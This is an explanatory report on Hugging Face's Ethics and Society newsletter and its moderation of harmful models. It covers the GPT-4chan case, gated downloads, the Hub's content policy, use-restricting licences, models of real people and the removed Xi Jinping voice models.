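# Hugging Face's Ethics and Society newsletter on open release, gated access and bias

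## The newsletter, the Hub and the GPT-4chan case of June 2022

Hugging Face runs the Hub, the main public website for sharing AI models and the data used to train them. Between September 2022 and January 2025, its staff wrote seven issues of an Ethics and Society newsletter on how a company committed to openness should treat models that can do harm. The company had already faced this question in June 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded a language model he had trained on one of the internet's most hateful message boards. Hugging Face had to decide what to do about the model before it had a policy for such cases.

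### What the Hub is

Hugging Face started in New York in 2016 as a chatbot maker and later turned to hosting other people's models. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of how such sites police what they host, Gorwa and Veale (2023) repeat the common description of the company as the GitHub of machine learning, after the site where programmers keep and share code. Uploading and downloading are free, and the company makes its money from extras, such as running models for customers.

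The Hub holds models, datasets and Spaces, which are small demos that run in a web browser. The newsletter calls any of these an "artifact". A downloaded model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned from its training data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model unmonitored on their own machine and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. The Hub's staff cannot recall a downloaded copy. Each model's page has room for a model card, a document in which the uploader describes the model's uses, limits, evaluations and risks. Some pages also have an inference widget, a box where visitors can type something and see the model's reply without downloading anything.

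Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 models on the Hub in August 2023, and Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, put the figure above two million. As of December 2026, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists more than three million models, one million datasets and two million Spaces. About half the models have fewer than 200 downloads each, according to Hugging Face (2026), and Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 of nearly 1.9 million models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Staff who reviewed every upload by hand would spend nearly all their time on models that few people use, and they would still have to guess which model might suddenly gain attention through a popular video.

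Models on the Hub also vary in how open they are. Longpre and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from open-source models, whose developers also disclose the training data. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. GPT-4chan was open in nearly every respect because its base model, its data and the code for running it were all public.

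### From upload to block

Yannic Kilcher is a Swiss machine-learning researcher whose YouTube videos mostly explain new AI papers. To make GPT-4chan, he fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model from the open-source group EleutherAI, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are routine there. Both the model and the dataset, which held more than 134 million posts, were publicly available, according to the university case study *Automated Trolling*.

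Kilcher then used the model to post on /pol/, the board whose style it had learned. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), he ran nine bots for 24 hours, and they posted about 15,000 times, by his count more than a tenth of all posts on /pol/ that day. The total passed 30,000 over a few days. The bots posed as people, but the frequency of their posts gave them away.

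In his account of the affair for the online magazine The Gradient, Andrey Kurenkov lists what came out alongside Kilcher's video of 3 June 2022: a website where anyone could talk to the model, code for running it on a server, and the weights, which were on the Hub with a widget. The model card included a prediction of many kinds of toxic output and strong advice against using the model in the real world without strict limits. Kilcher did not release the bots' code.

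Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, as its employee Lewis Tunstall wrote a few days later, but the feature that would have let him restrict downloads was not ready. In hindsight, Tunstall thought staff should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. On the day the video came out, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian medical doctor and AI safety researcher, alerted Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face on Twitter.

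Much of the argument then took place in a discussion thread on the model's page. In the thread, *Decision to Post*, KCramer could understand training a model on 4chan data and testing it, but not letting it write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied three days after the upload. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and wrote that the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. Hugging Face would still keep the model up if the model card and the video clearly warned about its problems and the inference widget was off, so that the site did not make the model easier to use.

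Delangue's reasons were that researchers could see what a model with this training would do and how it compared with others, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and that this would draw attention to the risks. Text from places like 4chan is already in the training data of large language models, and GPT-4chan might help researchers study it and perhaps remove it. Delangue also mentioned that GPT-4chan had outperformed GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. He thought this showed something about the limits of benchmarks.

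GPT-4chan's higher score on the truthfulness test meant less than it seemed to. Kurenkov explained in The Gradient that all these models score worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, because they have absorbed popular falsehoods and pick them. Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset probably made GPT-4chan forget some of the falsehoods and answer more randomly, which raises the score. By that logic, he wrote, training GPT-J on random strings would have worked even better. On the part where a model writes its own answers, a true but irrelevant reply counts as truthful. Kilcher told Vice that he had posted the weights so that others could reproduce his results, but he could have given them to researchers on request, as he had offered to do with the logs of the bots' conversations.

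Switching off the widget did little to reduce the larger danger. In KCramer's thread, a user called smurtis pointed out that visitors generating one reply at a time were less of a worry than someone using the weights to generate and post text automatically, as Kilcher had just done. Delangue had mentioned that a gating feature was coming, and smurtis suggested taking the model offline until it arrived.

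Staff rushed out the gating feature instead, which requires users to share contact details, accept terms or win approval before they can download a model. They gated GPT-4chan within days of the video, and soon afterwards the company disabled access altogether. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, reported that it did so because staff had found no licence or gate that would ensure that others used the model only for research. Users had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and copies circulated elsewhere. The closure also affected people with legitimate purposes, including a user who wrote in the thread that they had wanted the model for research and that the download had stopped working.

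The explanation makes more sense as a judgement about this one model, whose research value was modest and whose misuse had already been the subject of a popular video, than as a general rule. Taken literally, it sets a standard that no gate can meet, since nobody can ensure what a stranger does with a file once they have it. A host that applied that standard to every model could only release models openly or withhold them entirely.

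### The argument over access

Oakden-Rayner saw nothing wrong with building a model from 4chan posts and studying it. She objected that the posting experiment had exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to hateful machine-written text without their knowledge or consent, and said no research ethics board would have approved it. She also objected that anyone could now take the model and do the same. She pointed to medicine, which has established ways of sharing material that could harm research subjects. Applicants register, describe their planned research and sign a data use agreement. For MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, they must also pass a research ethics course. She wanted a similar process for GPT-4chan, which could also serve as a template for later models. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes her further proposal that Hugging Face, as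 "model custodian", should run an ethics review and put harmful models behind approval or usage agreements.

The comparison with medical archives fits the procedure better than the risk. Those archives restrict access mostly to protect the privacy of the patients in the data. GPT-4chan's likely victims were the people who would read its output, and the most worrying applicants were those who would lie on the form. Still, a form deters idle or impulsive applicants and, unlike an open download, records a name.

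Kilcher responded by asking Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm from the model's availability that would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or even a simple database of swear words. He also thought the Hub was the wrong target, because it only stored the model and had played no part in the experiment. He described the episode to Vice as a "prank and light-hearted trolling", said that nobody on 4chan had been "even a bit hurt", and argued that the model behaved too oddly to be useful in a targeted campaign.

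Kilcher's demand for a documented victim is weak because he made it within days of the release, when there had hardly been time for one to appear. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable and that this was enough. Kurenkov compared this demand to publishing a malware toolkit and remarking a few days later that nobody has shown any damage.

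Kilcher had a stronger argument when he asked what GPT-4chan added to the models already in circulation. If GPT-J could do the same job with no extra effort, blocking GPT-4chan would protect nobody. Kurenkov replied that it could not, because someone starting from GPT-J would have to find the data, fine-tune the model and get it running, all of which Kilcher had now done and explained in a video. Kilcher granted that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant, and nobody measured it. The project had taken roughly three months, which suggests that the finished weights saved an imitator some work, though part of that time may have gone into the bots, which Kilcher did not release.

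Evidence about how the model behaved in ordinary use was thin as well. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, tried the demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. She described three of the four replies as "off the rails" and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are too few to support that estimate, but the general character of the output was not in dispute, since Kilcher himself called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet".

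Other users objected to the block on principle. Gorwa and Veale quote one who wrote that a "model is a tool" and that whoever uses it is responsible for what they do with it. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued at more length that sharing a model is only telling other people how to use some mathematics. In this reader's view, only individuals have rights, not society as a whole, and nobody's rights are violated until someone uses the model against a particular person, in which case the user alone is to blame.

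This view of blame is coherent, but it doesn't settle what a host should do, because a host can decline to distribute something without accusing anybody of a wrong. Gorwa and Veale accept that models are tools but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because a single hateful post distresses those who see it, while a model can feed an automated system that produces such posts endlessly. They suggest that a host could judge a model by the use its developer intended, by misuse that has already happened, or by the uses that its abilities make likely. Kilcher denied having designed GPT-4chan to produce harmful content, so the test of intention gives an unclear answer. The other two tests give clear answers, because Kilcher had already misused the model himself and further misuse was easy to imagine.

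Opinion stayed divided outside the Hub. Users of Reddit's machine-learning forum and Hacker News mostly favoured Kilcher. On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the model's deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. Kilcher condemned the stream of transphobic abuse that Oakden-Rayner received for speaking up.

Hugging Face's staff had made these decisions with almost no written rules. The company's first terms of service, from May 2021, let it remove anything it had "a concern" about and gave hardly any guidance on what counted as a valid concern. The company introduced a Content Policy in August 2022.

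### The first issue

Kilcher suggested in the thread that a model's page was not the place for such a debate. Mitchell disagreed: "The model is open; so too is the discussion around it." On 22 September 2022 she signed the newsletter's first issue on behalf of a group of colleagues. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) is short and does not mention GPT-4chan, but parts of it read differently to someone who knows the case.

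Flagging is the clearest example. Mitchell wrote that the company had that week made it possible to flag a model or a Space for ethical or legal problems. In June, Oakden-Rayner had had to reach a member of staff through Twitter. The company had also recently opened public discussion pages for models, datasets and Spaces to anyone who could connect to the Hub, with a code of conduct. These features leave much of the work of noticing problems to users, which is perhaps unavoidable on a site of this size, but a harmful model can stay up for as long as nobody complains. Other work Mitchell listed included tools for evaluating models and finding biases in data, and the continuing development of open and responsible AI licences (the OpenRAIL family), which address the harms AI systems can cause.

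The group called itself the "Ethics and Society regulars" and was open to anyone in the company. Mitchell said it was "critical that we are not a dedicated team", because a company can only make decisions informed by values if everyone in it shares the responsibility. She has a point, since once a firm has an ethics department, everyone else can leave ethics to it. But a job that belongs to everyone is also easy to put off. Mitchell promised an issue every season, at each equinox and solstice, which would have made ten by the end of 2024, but the regulars published six.

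Mitchell also declined to give any "global list of values or principles". The regulars would instead look at each project in its context, consider its foreseeable effects and publish their thinking as they went. They did name some founding commitments (collaboration, transparency, responsibility), but these are too general to decide a case. Judging case by case lets staff consider the details and change their minds, as they did twice within days over GPT-4chan, but uploaders cannot know beforehand what the company will accept. This was already apparent in June, as Kilcher had asked before the release and there was no rule to point him to.

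### Later issues and the team behind them

Hugging Face's ethics page lists the next three issues as "Let's talk about bias!", "Ethical Openness at Hugging Face" and "Bias in Text-to-Image Models". A fifth issue followed, and then *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6*, published on 24 June 2024, which covers the quality of training data. Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee signed it for the regulars, and the byline lists eight more colleagues. They define good data as data that suits its purpose. For example, a model for predicting heart disease needs detailed patient histories and exact medication doses, but in most cases its data should not include patients' phone numbers.

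A seventh issue, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), followed on 13 January 2025 without the series title. Mitchell announced it as the "seasonal newsletter" and named Ghosh, Giada Pistilli and Sasha Luccioni as her co-authors. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human input. The issue still offers no list of values of its own. It takes the values that researchers and marketers attach to agents, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy, and sets out benefits and risks under most of them. But it reaches a general rule, which the first issue had avoided: the more control a user hands over, the greater the risk, so developers should not build fully autonomous agents, such as those that can write and run their own code beyond limits the developer controls.

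No eighth issue seems to have appeared. Several of the same people kept publishing separate posts on Hugging Face's blog, including 2025 posts on AI companionship, advertising in conversational AI and the European Union's AI Act.

Despite what Mitchell had written about dedicated teams, Hugging Face did have a closely connected one, its Machine Learning and Society team. In October 2025 Jernite, Pistilli and colleagues looked back on the team's first three years in a blog post (Hugging Face, 2025). The team dates from June 2022, the month of GPT-4chan, but it grew out of BigScience, an open project that Hugging Face hosted from January 2021 to May 2022. More than a thousand people from many disciplines took part in BigScience, working on large language models and the social and legal questions around them. The regulars were a looser and wider circle than the team, which contributed to their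 discussions. The overlap was large, though, and Jernite, Pistilli and their two co-authors are all on the byline of the sixth issue.

They describe what they have learned as four working principles. The first is to start from the AI that people are building on the Hub, across different communities and budgets, so that the research does not fit only one way of making models. Another is to respect other disciplines, because most of the team's questions are only partly technical, and the team often does best by explaining the technology to outsiders or by turning methods from other fields into technical tools. A third is that open science should let outsiders question how the team framed the problem and adapt the methods to their own needs, as well as verify the results. The fourth is to avoid treating ethics, regulation, sustainability and design as interchangeable, since each sets different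 requirements for the same system. By its own count, the team produced more than 60 pieces of research and other output in those three years, but the post gives no example of a decision about the Hub that any of it changed.

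## The third issue: gated access and the moderation of models

The newsletter's fullest account of how Hugging Face deals with harmful models is its third issue, "Ethical Openness at Hugging Face" (*Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, 2023). Irene Solaiman, who worked on AI policy at the company, is the first of its nine authors. They argue that open development spreads power by letting many people build AI that fits their own needs and values and look for its harms. They say it also weakens control over risk. They accept that a host has some responsibility when its site amplifies harm, which often falls on minority communities.

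The newsletter concludes that release should not be "all-or-nothing". The same model can be useful in one setting and harmful in another, so a host that can only publish or block will get many cases wrong. With more controls between those two options, more people can take part at less risk. This conclusion suits a company that depends on people sharing models, but it also reflects experience. Staff had rushed out a gate for GPT-4chan because they had so few options between open release and removal.

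### Six levels of access

The argument draws on a framework that Solaiman developed separately in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which sorts AI systems by how much outsiders can do with them. The examples below show how developers first released each system.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
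| Gradual or staged | More over time, as the developer studies the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights, though other parts, such as the training data, may be missing | Meta's OPT-175B |
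| Fully open | Download everything, including the data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

Systems further down the table are easier for outsiders to study but harder to control. A developer that offers a model through an API can limit the number of requests, watch for misuse and cut off a user. Once people have the weights, the developer loses those controls, and people can also remove the safety filter.

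The six levels describe what people with access can do, while gating determines who gets access, so it is not one of the levels. A developer can therefore put a gate in front of a hosted system, an API or a download. Only a fully open system, by definition, cannot have one.

Gates are less effective for downloads than for hosted systems. A developer can revoke someone's access to a hosted system, but a person who has downloaded a model keeps it. Gates on the Hub control downloads, except for those on Spaces, which run on the site. Staged release has a similar problem. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

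### What happens to a flagged model

Any logged-in user can flag a model, dataset, Space or discussion. The flag opens a conversation in the page's community tab, where the reporter explains the problem and the owner can reply. The newsletter asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to address reports, and moderators can close discussions that turn abusive. This public process suits a dispute about a badly documented model, but it is less suitable for someone who would have to report publicly that a model makes sexual images of them.

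For sexual or violent material, the issue describes a milder measure, the "Not For All Audiences" tag. When the owner adds it to the model card, visitors see a warning they must click through, unless they have switched warnings off in their settings. Other users can propose the tag, but it takes effect only if the owner accepts it. The tag helps people avoid material they did not ask to see, but it does not restrict access to the model.

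Staff look at three aspects of an artifact: where it came from, how its developers have handled it and how people have used it. If the community flags a model as high risk, they consider four responses:

- making it less visible in the trending tab and in feeds
- asking for the gating feature to be switched on
- asking for the model to be made private
- disabling access

Suppose someone uploads an image model fine-tuned on photographs of a television presenter and describes it as a parody tool. A user flags it. Staff would want to know whether the presenter agreed to let the photographs be used (origin), whether the uploader has set any limits and responds to the report (handling), and whether people are already sharing sexual pictures made with the model (use). If the uploader is cooperative and the pictures are harmless, staff might only remove the model from the trending tab, though anyone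 with a link could still download it. If they were less sure about its users, they could ask the uploader to add a gate. If the presenter objected, they could ask the uploader to make the model private, which would hide it from the public. If the uploader refused or sexual pictures were circulating, they could disable access.

The example needs some guesswork because the issue gives no thresholds and does not require staff to try the milder responses first. The issue also leaves the two middle measures to the owner. That works if the owner was careless, but an owner who wants the presenter's likeness to spread can decline them.

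Hugging Face also stores a copy of the issue on the Hub, in a dataset called BlogPostOpenness, and the copy differs on this point. It lists "Gating access to ML artifacts" as something the company itself would do, after the request to make a model private. The copy also lacks the sentence asking owners to address reports, so it may be an earlier draft. When an uploader refuses to gate a model, staff who can only request a gate must choose between hiding the model from feeds and blocking it, while staff who can impose one have a middle course. The copy is closer to what happened in June 2022, when staff gated GPT-4chan themselves.

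### How a gate works

Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models* describes gating mainly as a tool for model owners. Models are not gated by default. An owner can enable access requests in the model's settings and add further questions to the request form.

Under automatic approval, the default, users get access as soon as they share their personal information. Under manual approval, each request waits in a list until the owner accepts or rejects it. Hugging Face notes that rejected users cannot apply again and that owners can withdraw access at any time in either mode. Owners can also download a report on access. Approval always goes to individuals, so each member of a laboratory has to apply separately.

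A gate with automatic approval gives the owner a list of the people who requested access, but it turns nobody away beforehand. Manual approval lets the owner choose who gets access, but someone has to read the requests and have some basis for judging them. Hugging Face says gating is commonly used to give early access to research models before a wider release. A leak matters much less in that case, because the developer intends to publish the model anyway.

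### What gates can and cannot stop

Solaiman calls the gating of downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism". Researchers share things with colleagues, and the releasing organisation cannot see whether an approved user has shared a password or the weights. She still thinks a gate is worth having because it makes sharing harder. But she also notes the drawback that whoever controls the gate makes the important decisions, which adds to the concentration of power that openness is supposed to reduce.

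Gorwa and Veale are more critical of gates, which they describe as one form of friction, a group of measures between hiding content and removing it. They suggest that a gate may be closer to psychological "friction theatre" than to real protection against abuse, because the Hub does not verify the contact details users submit. They see some legal value in making users click to accept terms, since courts generally treat this as a stronger agreement than terms merely posted on a page. That value shrinks if the user gave a false name. Uploaders could verify users themselves. Meta did something like this for Llama 2 in 2023 by giving the Hub a regularly updated list of approved email addresses, but few small developers have the staff or the motive to do the same.

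Even careful vetting of access requests does not control what approved users publish afterwards. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, point out that fine-tuned versions of a gated model, and even direct copies, need not be gated. To show the risk of impersonation, they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on the emails of two people from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails, and got it to write convincing requests for money in each person's style. Someone planning such a fraud could use an ungated copy without filling in Meta's form.

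This gap could be large, because much of the Hub's traffic goes through people who repackage other developers' models. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that do this accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A compressed version of Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. Nobody has measured how many repackaged versions keep the original gate.

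Iofinova and colleagues want the Hub to apply a model's gate to any models derived from it, with automatic checks for similarity between models. They also suggest slightly changing the weights in each downloaded copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the person who downloaded it. The first proposal would close the easiest way around a gate, though only on the Hub. It would also let the original developer decide who may use work that others have built on the model.

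Gated models still account for a small share of downloads. According to Longpre and colleagues, that share was close to zero up to 2022 and over 3.6% in 2025. Models that only required users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4% of downloads in 2025, down from 3.3% in 2024, while models that also required users to share information accounted for 1.2%. These figures do not measure how many models are gated or how many people gave up at a gate.

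Gates get in the way of some legitimate users. In *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 662 discussion threads from the pages of 38 popular models on the Hub. Access permission was the most common topic for general language models, accounting for 69 of 331 threads. One rejected user had supplied only a name and an affiliation, "independent researcher", and suspected that one or the other was the reason. Another said that permission normally took less than two hours, but a request for a Llama 4 model had been pending for three days. Most of the access threads concerned Llama, which made up a third of the general language models in the sample, so the complaints partly reflect how one company runs its gate. People who got access without trouble also had little reason to post.

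*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes keeping open release for most models. The most capable ones, if they exceed a safety threshold but still have clear scientific value, could be downloaded only by researchers with verified credentials. Like Lauren Oakden-Rayner's proposal for GPT-4chan, this borrows from medical archives. Verification would deal with false names, but it would not prevent an approved researcher from leaking the weights, and it might make access even harder for independent researchers.

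Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. In Solaiman's terms, this replaces a gated download with a hosted system, where the operator can still deny people access. For a model dangerous enough to need either, sandboxes are the more convincing of the two ideas, but somebody has to pay for the computing, and some research requires direct access to the weights.

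### The Content Policy

In August 2022, Hugging Face introduced a Content Policy that distinguished "human" content, such as comments, from "technical" content, meaning models and datasets. Gorwa and Veale report that the policy gave fairly clear guidelines for human content but stated no principles for technical content, and only invited feedback on it in a public discussion. Two months after GPT-4chan, the policy still had no rule about similar models.

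The June 2023 revision dropped the division and listed every kind of restricted content, from malware and harassment to sexual content involving minors. It also adopted the newsletter's three aspects (origin, handling and use) as the basis for moderating a model. Gorwa and Veale note that some entries in the list depend on the content's intended purpose and others on the harm it causes, while the frequent word "promotes" could cover both. The revision also restricted content that breaks "any applicable law or regulation", apparently in any country. It gave uploaders far more guidance than Yannic Kilcher had, but the company kept wide discretion.

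Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains the revision in terms of consent, which it calls a core value. The law on people's rights over their work, image and privacy was still developing, and the company wanted a principle it could apply in the meantime. Consent was to apply both to what users see on the site and to how models represent people. The same announcement says that the company prefers users and owners to resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". These two commitments conflict when a model copies someone's face. That person may have no account on the Hub and not know the model exists, so a settlement between its users and its owner would not involve the person whose consent is needed.

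The policy has since become firmer. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces part of the version online in August 2026, which lets the company remove content and suspend accounts, and lets users contest decisions. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", and ConductAtlas also quotes a clause that keeps consent as a core value when staff assess content outside the listed categories. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

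That last duty was a response to concerns about compliance from Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety (2025) reported that Australians had used models downloaded from sites like the Hub to make sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. Hugging Face then changed its terms, which it must enforce when it learns of a breach or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*. The newsletter had treated moderation as something for the company and its community to work out together, but a regulator can now penalise the company if they fail to do so for this category of harm.

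### Models of real people

The commitment to consent faced its hardest test in 2025. That May, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce real people, after pressure from payment processors. Its users organised on the chat platform Discord to save the models and uploaded many of them to the Hub. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to the Hub, using a list from two researchers at the University of Zurich. Most depicted female celebrities. The reporter did not test what each model could produce, and a few, such as two of Vladimir Putin, have an obvious use in satire. But earlier reporting had shown that people used Civitai's models to make sexual images without consent.

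The uploaders had given the models names like "LORA" or "Test model", so searching the Hub for a celebrity's name found nothing. A separate website matched each model's old Civitai page, or the digital fingerprint of its file, to the new copy. Flagging does little to help, because a visitor has no reason to report something called "Test model". The fingerprints could have helped the Hub's staff as much as the archivists, at least until uploaders began altering the files slightly, which changes the fingerprint.

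These models may not have broken the rules. The policy restricts sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbids a model of a real person, which produces sexual images only if someone asks for them. According to Gorwa and Veale, the 2023 list included content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". That wording seems to cover such models whether or not anyone used them to make sexual images. Either the clause had been removed by 2025 or it was unclear whether it applied to models. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

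Outside reports sometimes lead Hugging Face to remove models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes models designed to make sexual images of celebrities, some of them teenagers. Transformer considered these models clear breaches of Hugging Face's policy and sent the company the links. Hugging Face removed some of the models and left others up.

Finding such models without a list is much harder. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), including Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, treat evaluating thousands of models at once as an unsolved technical problem. They note that hosts can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies. New models arrive constantly and work in different ways, and testing what each could do after further fine-tuning takes a great deal of computing.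 Methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights might help, and could also support the inherited gates that Iofinova and colleagues want. These methods would show which base model "Test model" came from, but staff would still have to work out whose face it was trained on.

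## Licences that restrict use, and the removal of the Xi Jinping singing models

Gating a model on the Hub limits who can download it, but not what people do with it afterwards. Licences were meant to fill part of that gap. In the newsletter's third issue, Hugging Face lists promoting Open Responsible AI Licenses (OpenRAIL) among its safeguards, with the language model BLOOM and the code-writing models of the BigCode project as examples. Hugging Face makes no separate argument for licences in that issue. They fall under its general case for having more controls between open release and removal, since a developer worried about misuse can publish the weights with conditions attached.

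### How an OpenRAIL licence works

Open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use software for any purpose. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed adding legally enforceable conditions on how people use AI models and code. Under an OpenRAIL licence, anyone may use, alter and share the model as long as they avoid the uses the licence forbids.

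One clause in the licence of BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, forbids using a model "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" (quoted in McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, 2025). Gorwa and Veale list other uses that OpenRAIL forbids, including predicting people's health to set insurance prices, trying to predict criminality, and making realistic depictions of people or events without disclosing that they are synthetic. Someone who breaks a condition loses the right to use the model.

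Anyone who publishes a derived model must pass the restrictions on. Gupta (2025), in *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses*, compares this with copyleft, the open-source rule that modified versions of a program must keep the same licence. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an OpenRAIL image model on old film posters and uploads the result. A studio that downloads the poster model must follow the original developer's restrictions, even if it has never heard of that developer.

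These terms are more likely to be binding if users have to click to accept them, because a click is evidence that users had the chance to read them. BigCode's model StarCoder had a dialogue box that required users to accept the licence and share their contact details before they could download the model. Gorwa and Veale note that even a click may not make the terms binding in some jurisdictions.

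### Adoption since 2022

OpenRAIL spread quickly at first. In Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing*, Paul Keller and Nicolò Bonato found OpenRAIL licences on 0.54% of the Hub's model repositories in late September 2022 and on 9.81% by the end of January 2023. Stable Diffusion probably explains much of the rise, because anyone who fine-tuned the image generator had to keep its OpenRAIL licence. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), text-to-image models were the most common kind of model with a use-restricting licence in January 2024, and responsible AI licences were the second most common type of licence on the Hub.

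OpenRAIL's share of licensed models then fell as the Hub grew. McDuff and colleagues put it at over 20% around the start of 2024 and 12.1% in 2025, though the 2025 figure may include similar licences from outside the OpenRAIL family. That year, almost 650,000 of the 1.7 million models they examined had a licence, so the 12.1% amounts to less than 5% of all the models. In May 2026, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) ranked OpenRAIL third, behind Apache and MIT, among about 2.9 million models. Almost 70% of those models had no licence.

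Use restrictions have spread more widely than OpenRAIL itself. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who co-wrote the third issue, told Analytics India Magazine that he expected large companies to adopt this kind of licence in the long run. Many did, but they wrote their own terms. Meta's Llama licence, Google's policy for its Gemma models and several DeepSeek licences all forbid listed uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts custom licences with use restrictions, including OpenRAIL, on 17.8% of the Hub's top 500 models, and Gemma's separate policy covers another 3.4%. Permissive licences still cover 61.4%, but Longpre and colleagues found that licences with use policies were taking a growing share of downloads from unrestricted ones.

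### What happens to the restrictions downstream

Most derived models on the Hub keep their parent's licence label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found a different licence in 14.98% of them. Most changes were from stricter licences to looser ones. For example, models that dropped Gemma's licence most often switched to Apache or MIT, even though developers who share a model derived from Gemma must include a copy of its agreement. Laufer and his co-authors suspect that developers feel the pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal action.

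In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that successive licences were incompatible in about 35% of the licence patterns they traced between language models. The most common conflict was dropping a ban on commercial use, while 19.3% of the conflicts involved replacing an AI licence that restricts use with an ordinary one.

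Restrictions are lost far more often when a model moves from the Hub into an application on GitHub. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that applications kept the label of a machine-learning licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's licence, in only 0.4% of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different sample and put the figure at 4.2%. Even StarCoder's dialogue box made little difference at this stage. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the machine-learning label.

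A missing label doesn't prove that anyone has harassed people with StarCoder, or even broken its licence. A developer might put an MIT label on their own code while the program fetches the model from the Hub, where the original terms still apply to it. The number of violations researchers find depends heavily on how they score such cases. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) counted 35.5% of moves from model to application as violations, using rules that include the duty to pass on AI-specific terms. Under the European Union's compatibility rules, which they say miss those terms, the figure was 3.2%. Still, the next developer who reads only the application's label will not learn that some uses are forbidden.

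Finding out whether people obey the restrictions is harder still. McDuff and colleagues explain that a scanner can detect a licensed model in a program but is much less able to show how people use the program. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Meta could learn of such use only from outside reports.

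### The Xi Jinping models

In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model and a Space that imitated the voice of Xi Jinping, China's president. Both belonged to a user called WitchHuntTV. The model, XiJinPing_Singing, presumably let people generate songs in Xi's voice. The Space was named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a nickname that Xi's critics use for him. WitchHuntTV had apparently built both on SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion (so-vits-svc), software that turns one person's singing into another person's voice. Hugging Face had removed an earlier Xi voice model in 2022.

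The licence for so-vits-svc, software upstream of the singing model, prohibits "religious and political activities", and staff cited this clause to justify removing the model. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder also cited the company's own rule against impersonating people without consent. Visitors to the model's page would have had little warning of the political clause, because the page gave the licence as GPL 3.0, a standard copyleft licence that does not restrict political use. A user named Ailyth (2023) had opened and closed an ethics report on that page on the same day in February.

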